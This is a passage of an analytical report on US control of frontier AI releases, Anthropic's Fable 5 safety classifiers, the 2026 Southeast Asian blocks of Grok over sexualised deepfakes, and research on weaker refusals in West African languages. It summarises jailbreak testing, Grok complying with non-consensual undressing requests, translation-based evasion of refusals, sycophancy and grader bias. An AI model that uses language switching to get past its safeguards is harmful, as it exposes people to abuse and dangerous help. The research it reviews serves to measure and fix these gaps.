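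The British defence think tank RUSI, in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, expects developing countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and on their own projects, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America, UlizaLlama in Africa and Sarvam in South Asia. Kerry puts the total at about 135 government-funded "sovereign AI" projects in some 46 countries. The June order can't have caused most of these (Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February, for example), but it did give their backers a better argument for future funding.

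Few governments broke with the US over the order. In late June, while it was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments' attitude was to join the scheme, work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

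### The G7 talks and the limited release of GPT-5.6

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, while both models were still off. Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended a session there on 17 June. Governments tried to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced capabilities. RUSI reports that the meeting did not discuss the order and produced nothing conclusive beyond remarks about collaboration and regulation. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that a scheme for only some countries would increase fears of a gap in capability and cybersecurity. A country outside the G7 could easily have been worse off if the talks had succeeded, since its rivals for investment would have had a guarantee of access that it lacked.

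Washington got much the same result without a legal order when OpenAI made its next release. On 26 June the company launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch and said it changed course at the government's request. According to Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, OpenAI added that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. The administration consented to a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later.

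OpenAI did not have to agree, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it did so because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The center is hostile to Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also describes a "de facto licensing regime".

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approves releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts may be accurate in a narrow sense, because an administration that approves the list of early users, and can use export law against a lab that ignores it, has little need to approve the release itself.

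### The unpublished framework

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It invited developers to give the US government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Intelligence and security agencies would build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA director would decide which models count as "covered". Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

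Officials presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August, and the companies present agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* reports, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. During the review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit their own staff's access.

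Axios could not establish who the trusted partners would be, or whether any foreign government could become one. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) found that the thresholds and the partner list were just as unclear to much of the American industry. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that nobody outside the administration knew how the partner programme worked. The framework was still secret on 13 October, and one of the unknowns listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was whether it prevents labs from sharing models with other governments at all.

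One reason to keep the hacking test classified is that a published threshold might help a developer stay just under it. It is much harder to think of a security reason for hiding which countries may apply and how. RUSI contrasts the American arrangement with the EU's powers to inspect models, which rest on a published law that companies and governments can read even if they disagree with it.

### Foreign access since August

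The clearest information about foreign access came from a dispute with Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests models before release by voluntary agreement with the labs. In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, which it first offered only to a set of American organisations.

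The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Repairing American systems first makes some sense, but the British institute wanted the model so that it could test it for dangers. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch, and in July it was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. If the policy already existed then, officials did not apply it strictly.

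On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request within weeks, after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Labs could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Private-sector access to Mythos 5.1 was also widening through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

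### A mistake, or a lasting power

The June order can look like a mistake that the government quickly corrected. Officials acted on one disputed report, pulled a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and restored access in under three weeks. Since 1 July, nobody has had to prove their nationality to use Fable. The order also worked against the administration's plan to sell American AI to the world. In February, the administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had offered in India to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy.

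Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) interprets the same events as the start of a system in which countries receive different versions of American AI, with the best reserved for Americans and close allies. It compares this with arms exports, where the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced equipment for itself and sold allies less capable versions. But a lab can change, limit or cut off a hosted model at any time, whereas a fighter aircraft stays much the same after delivery. The article expects Japan, Britain, Australia and a few European states to bargain for better models and shorter delays, and other countries to get weaker versions with less notice before they are withdrawn.

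The evidence since June fits neither reading completely but is closer to the idea of a lasting power. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Mythos 5 went back to American organisations first, GPT-5.6 started with a list the government had seen, and Mythos 5.1 also began with Americans only. One mistake would not explain all of these. But Washington has not published a ranking of countries, and there is no good evidence that ordinary users in Kenya get a weaker Fable than users in Ohio. So far, American organisations seem to get access first, and everyone else gets it days or weeks later. Those delays matter most for models that find security flaws. Chicago Policy Review's forecast would look much stronger if a general release left out named countries, or if a second is-informed letter exempted some allies from the start.

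Washington's power is strongest over models that American companies run on their own servers, and the August framework does not restrict open-weight models. Britain's experience in October is the best evidence that a foreign government can change an American decision about access. Britain had a well-funded testing institute that American labs already worked with, and a minister who could get a hearing in Washington. Most countries have neither, and the administration has published no procedure by which they could apply.

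## Who sets the safety filters: Fable 5's classifier and the Grok blocks in Southeast Asia

Fable 5 came back on 1 July 2026 with a stricter safety filter than at launch, after Anthropic revised the filter with the US government. Six months earlier, three Southeast Asian governments had blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because its filter was too loose. Fable's new filter applied to users everywhere. Grok's filter changed partly worldwide and partly country by country, while several larger governments were also pressing xAI, so it is harder to tell what the three blocks achieved.

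### How Fable 5's classifiers work

Fable's classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. An article that the model finds while searching can therefore trigger a block.

The classifiers screen for offensive hacking, biology and chemistry that could be used for either medicine or weapons, and some technical work on building large language models. They also screen for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a rival model.

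In Claude's own apps, a weaker Claude model normally answers the blocked request, and the app notifies the user of the switch. Opus 4.8 handles hacking requests, and Opus 5 handles biology and chemistry requests. Companies that build products on Fable have to set up this fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a reason code and no answer, so a pharmacy app in Accra might leave a customer's question unanswered. Anthropic also charges for some requests it blocks before any answer appears, in the categories where it reports the fewest false alarms.

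The classifiers block some harmless requests by design. On a scale from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous, Anthropic starts blocking before the point where danger begins, and calls the range of probably harmless requests it blocks a "safety margin". A wide margin catches more of the dangerous requests that look innocent. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a trick that gets only slightly past the classifier will mostly unlock harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

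Even an accurate classifier with no margin would mostly block innocent people, because they far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose 100 in every million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one percent of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each dangerous one.

At launch, Fable's classifiers triggered in less than five percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But while someone drafting contracts would rarely have triggered them, a biologist would have done so constantly, because Anthropic initially chose to block almost all biology questions. In return, Anthropic got a filter that was hard to break. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, which would make the model respond as if it had no safeguards.

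### What changed after the talks with Washington

In over 99 percent of cases, the classifier that Anthropic trained during the June shutdown blocks the technique Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic has not published how many more false alarms programmers get as a result.

According to Anthropic, the technique had only reached into the safety margin. If so, programmers in every country got more interruptions and very little extra protection. The interruptions are easier to justify if the US government was right that the technique opened the way to a cyber weapon.

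Anthropic has also begun drafting a standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. The score could determine whether the next jailbreak discovered leads to a small repair or a stricter filter for everyone, including users abroad. Anthropic invited other companies to join the drafting but made no such offer to foreign governments, although it hopes the work might become a template for global coordination.

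Anthropic announced the other burden on users, 30 days of data storage, at launch on 9 June, three days before the order, so it did not come from the talks. It argued that skilled attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then deletes it would miss them. Ordinary subscribers lost nothing, since Anthropic already kept their data for a time. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that the rule overrode contracts in which Anthropic had promised businesses it would store nothing, including those that reached the models through other companies' platforms, and that these businesses could not opt out.

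### Who got Anthropic to loosen its filters

Anthropic has since relaxed much of this, mostly because paying customers complained. The fastest change came after developers objected to the filter on language-model research, which had at first worked invisibly. Within days, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback and admitted that hiding the filter had been "the wrong tradeoff", as Willison recorded.

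In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter after consulting experts inside and outside the company. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results should now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

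With Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users had been trying to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

The storage rule lasted less than three months. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, hospitals and law firms couldn't use the models without breaking privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use. Under the replacement, customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, where automated systems scan it and send warnings to the customer's staff. Until that system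 is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits more than 100 customers with shaping the design. Most of the named customers are large American firms, such as Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Visa and Comcast, and the talks included every American bank that regulators class as globally important. European law had some influence on the design, but only through customers that had to obey it and that Anthropic wanted to keep. A Kenyan bank with the same objection benefits if Anthropic accepts its application, but Anthropic did not define who is eligible.

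### How three countries blocked Grok

In late 2025, users of Musk's social network X found that they could post a photo of a real person and have Grok undress that person. The images appeared publicly on X, and at least 23,000 of them depicted child sexual abuse, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Citing internal documents reported in the press, Vergnolle adds that Grok's safety team apparently had two or three people for most of 2025. Anthropic, by comparison, doubled the number of staff working on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch.

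Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, was the first of the three to act. It sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January 2026 demanding technical measures to stop content that broke Malaysian law, including Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report bad images. The MCMC found this insufficient because it did not address the risks in the tool's design and operation, the Malaysian news agency Bernama reported.

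Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on 10 January, before that exchange had finished. It acted under a 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services. Article 9 requires operators to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited content, according to RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* (2026). Malaysia blocked Grok the next day but left the rest of X running. The Philippines followed on 16 January, when its telecoms commission cut off access within 24 hours of a request from the technology ministry and the national cybercrime centre.

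None of the three governments that blocked Grok needed a new AI law to do it. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary for a Singapore think tank, attributes the blocks mainly to experience rather than religious conservatism, since other conservative countries saw the same images and did much less. All three governments had blocked pornography, gambling or illegal sales online before, so they already had the laws and the technical routine. A government could use the same routine to block a chatbot for criticising it.

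### What xAI changed, and where

xAI made its first change on 9 January, before any country had blocked Grok. It limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but left it free in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

X announced a bigger change on 14 January. The company said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, a restriction that applied to all users worldwide. It also began to geoblock (block by user location) the generation of new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as DW quoted the statement. X did not list the jurisdictions, though TechSpot (2026) reported that Britain was one.

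A country-specific filter like this depends on a local law against the images and on how X interprets that law. It also applies based on the user's location, but the person harmed is the one in the photo. A man in a country without such a law could still generate an image of a woman in Manila.

The announced changes left large gaps. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) reported that on 15 January the Associated Press could still edit images with a free account, through a button on X and in the Grok app. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reported that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found Grok was still producing sexualised images on 19 January.

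Reuters ran the most careful test, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so a stricter filter was possible. But the reporters also found that Grok's public account was producing far fewer such images than before.

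### The terms on which access returned

The Philippines got the most specific promises. xAI pledged to disable the image-manipulation features that could produce deepfakes and to exclude pornography, and DZRH's *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms* describes these as changes to the local version. On 21 January, five days after imposing the block, the government announced that it would lift it. By 23 January officials were describing milder changes, with tighter limits on prompts about real people and stronger enforcement of user rules, according to Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in Phl after safety fixes* (2026). ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported that Renato Paraiso, a senior official at the cybercrime centre, said the centre had checked the safeguards and was satisfied.

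Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, two days after officials met X's representatives. X confirmed that it had put the required measures in place, but the regulator did not disclose them. Indonesia restored access conditionally on 1 February, based on a written commitment from X. A ministry official, Alexander Sabar, called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", according to the Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

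Reuters got its 29 images a few days after Philippine officials said they were satisfied. Filipino users may have had a stricter version than reporters in London and New York, or the officials' check may have missed what Reuters found. Running Reuters' prompts from Manila, Jakarta and Kuala Lumpur would have settled this quickly, but no one seems to have published such a test. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted such material.

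### How much credit the three countries deserve

The Philippines blocked Grok two days after X announced the worldwide change, so the block can't have caused that change. At most, the Philippines had added to the pressure by saying that a block was coming.

Indonesia and Malaysia have a better claim to have influenced the safety filters. X announced new rules for Grok four days after the first block, when they were still the only governments that had blocked it. But Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation, and it can fine a company up to ten percent of its worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The EU was looking into violations, France and India had sent warnings, and Brazil had called for an inquiry. California announced an investigation on the same day as X's announcement.

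Larger markets, with larger fines, probably influenced X more, and reports on the geoblock named Britain. The two blocks may well have made the company act sooner, since it had answered earlier criticism by blaming users and the press. The dates alone can't show how much each of these pressures mattered. The company's internal messages might, and some could come out in court, because two US state attorneys general sued Musk's companies in November over the images, as The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reported.

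The three governments can fairly take credit for the written commitments and local changes, whatever those were worth, because X and xAI made them to regain access. They also got them quickly. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January and had not finished it by early December, when a separate EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. The slower route might still achieve more. Vergnolle argues that the Commission should use the case to stop platforms from leaving built-in chatbots out of their risk assessments, as X did with Grok in three annual reports. Unlike a promise about bikini pictures, such a rule would also cover the next product.

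Trajano worries that if countries act alone, companies will face a patchwork of rules and people will stay unprotected wherever safeguards are weakest. Trajano instead proposes that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, adopt a common position, with risk assessments and talks with regulators before a product enters the market.

### Why a block would not work on Fable's filter

Threatening to block a chatbot is reasonable when the complaint is that it allows too much, because a block removes the harm at once and the company has to tighten the filter to get its users back. The threat makes little sense against a filter that refuses too much. If Ghana blocked Fable because the classifier interrupts its programmers, they would lose the partial access they have now.

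The law also helps governments challenge filters that are too loose, but not ones that are too strict. Indonesia could cite a regulation that Grok had broken, while no country is likely to have a law that obliges an American company to answer a question about toxins. Grok's victims could also recognise themselves in the pictures and complain, whereas a researcher who gets a weaker answer from Opus 5 has probably lost an hour and doesn't report it to the government.

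There is also a good argument for using the same Fable filter in every country. Someone in Quito could use an exploit against a hospital in Oslo, and if one country were exempt from the hacking filter, anyone who could get an account there could avoid it. Anthropic instead makes exceptions for people and organisations vetted through its verification programmes for security and the life sciences. This makes more sense than exempting whole countries, but Anthropic still decides who passes.

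There is no good evidence on whether the filter hinders users in some countries more than in others. Anthropic publishes averages over all its users, with no breakdown by country, and there seems to be no independent study comparing refusals of lawful professional requests across countries. But there are reasons to expect a difference. Snakebite kills tens of thousands of people a year, mostly in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and antivenom research is toxicology. Lassa fever is endemic in West Africa and rare elsewhere, and research on it is virology. Anthropic itself cites the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from the study of snake venom, as an example of how hard it is to tell medicine from weapons work. Doctors who treat patients with these conditions should have noticed an improvement after August, but researchers who study them still get the weaker model unless Anthropic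 verifies them.

Malaysia's regulator has since turned to Anthropic over a complaint much closer to the one about Grok. In November it asked the company for details of a reported effort to influence voters, and it will decide whether to take legal action after reviewing them, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysia Seeks Anthropic Details Before Regulator Decides on Legal Action* (2026). Malaysia is also drafting a law on the use of AI.

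## Refusals in West African languages: what the measurements show

A lab can apply the same refusal rules in every country and still get different behaviour in different languages. Developers teach models what to refuse, and check the results, mostly in English. Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo each have tens of millions of native speakers, mainly in Nigeria, but they are low-resource languages, meaning that models have little digital text in them to learn from.

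Researchers have known since at least 2023 that GPT-4 refused harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages. That year, a team found that such requests got past its refusals 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent in high-resource languages (recounted in Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since, so those figures describe an older model. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, the 2026 paper, reviews 50 studies and lists only three safety benchmarks, or standard tests, for African languages. Only one of those is specifically about West Africa.

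### The LSR benchmark

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026), short for Linguistic Safety Robustness, tests refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. It has 14 harmful requests per language, on subjects such as physical violence and poisons, each paired with an English request that has the same purpose. Faruna ran the test on one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in January 2026. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of ten English phrases, such as "I can't" or "unable to provide", or was shorter than 20 words.

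Gemini refused about 90 percent of the requests in English and between 35 and 55 percent in the other four languages. Faruna summarises the loss in a measure called refusal centroid drift:

drift = 1 − (refusal rate in the local language ÷ refusal rate in English)

A drift of zero means that the model refuses as often as it does in English, and a drift of one means that it never refuses. At Faruna's rates, Gemini would refuse about 90 of 100 harmful requests in English and 40 in Hausa. That is a loss of 50 of its 90 refusals, so the drift is 50 ÷ 90, or 0.56. Faruna reports 0.50 for Hausa, after subtracting one rate from the other instead of following the formula. The drift values below follow the formula.

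| Language | Refused, of 100 harmful requests | Answered | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Yoruba | 55 | 45 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | 50 | 50 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | 40 | 60 | 0.56 |
| Igala | 35 | 65 | 0.61 |

These numbers are imprecise because each language was tested with only 14 requests, so a single reply changes the refusal rate by seven points. Yoruba and Igala are only about three replies apart. Faruna points out that refusals fell furthest in the languages with the least text online, which is plausible, but the order of the four could easily be chance. The fall from English to Igala, about eight replies out of 14, is unlikely to be chance.

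The requests differed in wording as well as language. To avoid machine translation errors, Faruna wrote the local requests directly in each language and gave them a cultural setting that speakers would recognise, while the English requests were blunt. Faruna concludes that language mattered more than wording, but the paper gives no refusal rates for English requests with the same setting.

The scoring is a bigger worry. If Gemini politely declined in Hausa, the program, which looks for English phrases, would count the reply as an answer unless it was very short. Faruna acknowledges this. If it happened often, the true gap is smaller than the one in the table, possibly much smaller. But Faruna documented four replies, one in each language, in which Gemini gave harmful advice that it had withheld in English. So the gap is real for some requests, but its size is uncertain.

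### What native speakers made of the replies

Native speakers can judge replies that a phrase-matching program can't. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. More than half of the requests were new and concerned Nigerian matters, such as election rumours and ethnic insults. Two native speakers per language judged whether each reply was harmful and whether the model had understood the request. The results come from a sample of 2,160 replies, 120 for each model in each language.

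| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Yoruba | Harmful replies in English | Harmful replies in Yoruba | Understood in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 55% | 13% | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 1% | 18% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 0% | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% | 34% | 11% | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 5% | 0% | 60% | 25% | 28% |

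GPT-4o mini is the clearest case of the failure that Faruna describes. It understood most of the Yoruba requests, refused almost none, and gave harmful replies more than twice as often as in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older version than the one LSR tested, refused less often in Yoruba than in English but also gave fewer harmful replies. Because the two tests used different requests and different versions of Gemini, this result doesn't refute LSR, but it does show that a refusal rate can be a poor measure of harm.

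Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 8B gave few harmful replies in Yoruba because they hardly understood the language. Llama often repeated the request instead of answering it. In Pidgin, which both models understood much better, harmful replies rose to 28 percent for Qwen3 and 46 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, well above their English rates. The risk was greatest in a language these models understood well enough to answer in, but where their safety training had less effect.

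The comprehension scores are rough. The annotators scored GPT-4o mini lower in English (50 percent) than in Yoruba, which can't be literally right. They may have counted many of its English refusals as failures to understand.

A model that gives useless replies can look perfectly safe or completely unsafe, depending on the scoring rule. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (*Minionese*, 2026) tested three small open-weight models in 18 languages and counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success for the attacker. By that rule, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 100 percent of plainly translated Yoruba requests. In Anyanwu's study, which used different requests, native speakers judged only 11 percent of the same model's Yoruba replies harmful. Ifebi and colleagues discarded incoherent replies using automatic checks of language and length, but a reply that merely repeats the question would probably pass those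 checks.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, got the opposite result in Hausa, where they counted every reply that was not harmful as a refusal. By that count, Qwen2.5 7B refused all 500 harmful requests, a better score than almost any model gets in English. But 96.2 percent of these refusals were low-quality text, and the model often did not engage with the Hausa. In the Minionese test, the same model failed on 75 percent of Yoruba requests.

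Garbled replies are useless for harmless questions as well as harmful ones. On harmless Hausa questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 26 out of 100 for helpfulness. Speakers of these languages can also get bad advice without asking for anything harmful. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes a case in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, told Hausa users that toxic local products were safe for people.

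### Why refusals fail to carry over

The usual explanation for weaker refusals in these languages is a shortage of training data. A model learns languages from large amounts of text before its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, and the refusal training works best in languages that the text covered well. Faruna cites earlier work in which safety training cut harmful output by about 45 percent in high-resource languages and 20 percent in low-resource ones. Language models also process words from under-represented languages as many small fragments, which makes their meaning harder to learn.

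None of this shows why a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba. The model may fail to detect that the request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. The replies look the same in both cases, so *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines what happens inside the models.

In tests across 23 languages, small open-weight models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) refused an average of 87.9 percent of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9 percent in six low-resource ones, including Yoruba. They refused only about ten percent of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so their refusals were not random.

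A model turns each request into a long list of numbers as it processes it. Aziz and colleagues averaged these numbers over many harmful requests in the high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference. They used this difference as a pattern representing harmfulness and could score any new request by how strongly it matched. When they suppressed the pattern, Qwen refused almost nothing and the other two models refused less than 15 percent of harmful requests. This is good evidence that the models use something like this pattern when they refuse.

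They then scored requests in the low-resource languages against the same pattern. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This was true even in some cases where the model answered most of the harmful requests. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and many scores were too low to trigger a refusal. Strengthening the pattern restored many refusals, though the low-resource languages needed a larger boost. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often detect the harm but don't refuse.

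The rival explanation is that the models barely detect the harm. Ifebi and colleagues looked for a similar internal signal and found both problems. In languages with moderate resources, such as Swahili and Hindi, the models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones but still complied with the harmful ones. In Yoruba and Zulu the signal weakened, and by the later stages of processing it distinguished the two at close to chance.

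The disagreement over Yoruba may come from the test material. Aziz and colleagues took their harmful requests from collections of dangerous prompts and their harmless ones from a general set of instructions. A model could partly separate the two sets by subject or style, without recognising that one is dangerous. Ifebi and colleagues used a much harder test of whether a model recognises harm, with matched pairs of requests that differ in only a few words, such as one for a letter inciting violence and one for a letter encouraging peace.

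This measure is also more sensitive to bad translation. Both teams used Google Translate, and if the Yoruba version obscures the few words that make a request harmful, even a perfect model could not tell the two requests in a pair apart. The near-guessing result might then partly reflect translation errors. Matched pairs written by Yoruba speakers and scored by the method of Aziz and colleagues would resolve most of this uncertainty.

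How to fix the problem depends on whether the model already recognises harm in Yoruba. If it does, a few dozen examples might be enough to adjust the point at which it refuses. If it doesn't, it probably needs much more Yoruba text in its training, which usually only the developer can afford.

Studies of other languages suggest that the weakness is not limited to West Africa. In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and found that the models were less safe in languages with fewer resources. They also found that requiring answers in a fixed format increased refusals without preventing harmful answers, which is another reason to distrust refusal counts.

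The weakness also affects behaviour other than refusing. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured in 38 languages how readily six open-weight models agree with a user regardless of the facts. They gave each model a statement and two replies, one agreeing with the user and one not, and recorded which reply the model rated as more likely. Because the model wrote nothing, garbled text could not distort the result. Mistral 7B preferred the agreeing reply 28 percent of the time in high-resource languages, 53 percent in low-resource ones, and 57 percent in languages almost absent from its training, such as Khmer and Lao. The gap was about as wide on dangerous subjects as on harmless ones.

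However, a model that understood neither of the two replies would pick the agreeable one about half the time. Mistral's rates of 53 and 57 percent are close to that, so they may reflect poor comprehension more than a tendency to agree. Some models agreed with harmful statements more than 70 percent of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is harder to explain by poor comprehension.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

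Most of this evidence concerns small or older models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) provides the best test of newer ones, repeating a well-known multilingual safety test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. It compared the rates of unsafe answers in three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and four high-resource ones. The gap had vanished for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it was 2.8 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

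Native speakers translated the requests in that test, so machine translation is unlikely to explain the good results. But the test has been public for years, and labs may have trained their models to pass it. None of its three low-resource languages is West African, and Swahili has far more text online than Igala.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an answer for West Africa. Five of its ten languages (Hausa, Igbo, Twi, Wolof and Yoruba) are from the region. It has about 2,000 harmful and harmless requests for each language, based on local situations, and native speakers checked the labels and translations. A separate model graded the tested models' replies on how well they handled the risk and how good their language was.

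OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 96.7 out of 100 for safety across the ten languages, compared with 98.8 in English. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7, compared with 87.8 in English. The gap was much wider for open-weight models. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 68.5, compared with 87.5 in English, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2, compared with 76. Many of the poor replies were again garbled or incomplete, so the model failed to help by accident. GPT-OSS-20B, the model in the Hausa case, scored 6.4 out of 100 for the quality of its language.

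The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, is an OpenAI model, and it gave the top marks to another OpenAI model. Azime and colleagues also had people check a sample of the grades. Automatic graders can err in a consistent direction. Aziz and colleagues compared their grader, GPT-4o mini, with human readers on 600 replies in low-resource languages. The two agreed on 92.5 percent, but in 32 of the 45 disagreements the grader labeled the reply a refusal and the human reader did not. That kind of error makes models look safer than they are.

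Translation can hide a gap in refusals as well as create one. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that plain translation into four other African languages no longer reliably gets past the filters, but that human translations drew more harmful answers than machine translations in isiXhosa and isiZulu.

The best closed models have probably narrowed the gap a great deal in the larger African languages, while small open-weight models have not. Shah and colleagues point out that people with poor internet connections or little computing power are likely to rely on those small models. For Igala, LSR's 14 requests to one model remain the main evidence. Running them again on a current model and having speakers read the replies would take little work, because there would be only 70 replies, including the English ones.

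### Remedies and how well they worked

Aziz and colleagues used their explanation to design a fix. In each low-resource language, they used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples to set a threshold above which a request counts as harmful. They then strengthened the internal pattern for requests above the threshold and removed it for the rest. Across the six languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9 to 12.7 percent. Replies took at most about two percent longer.

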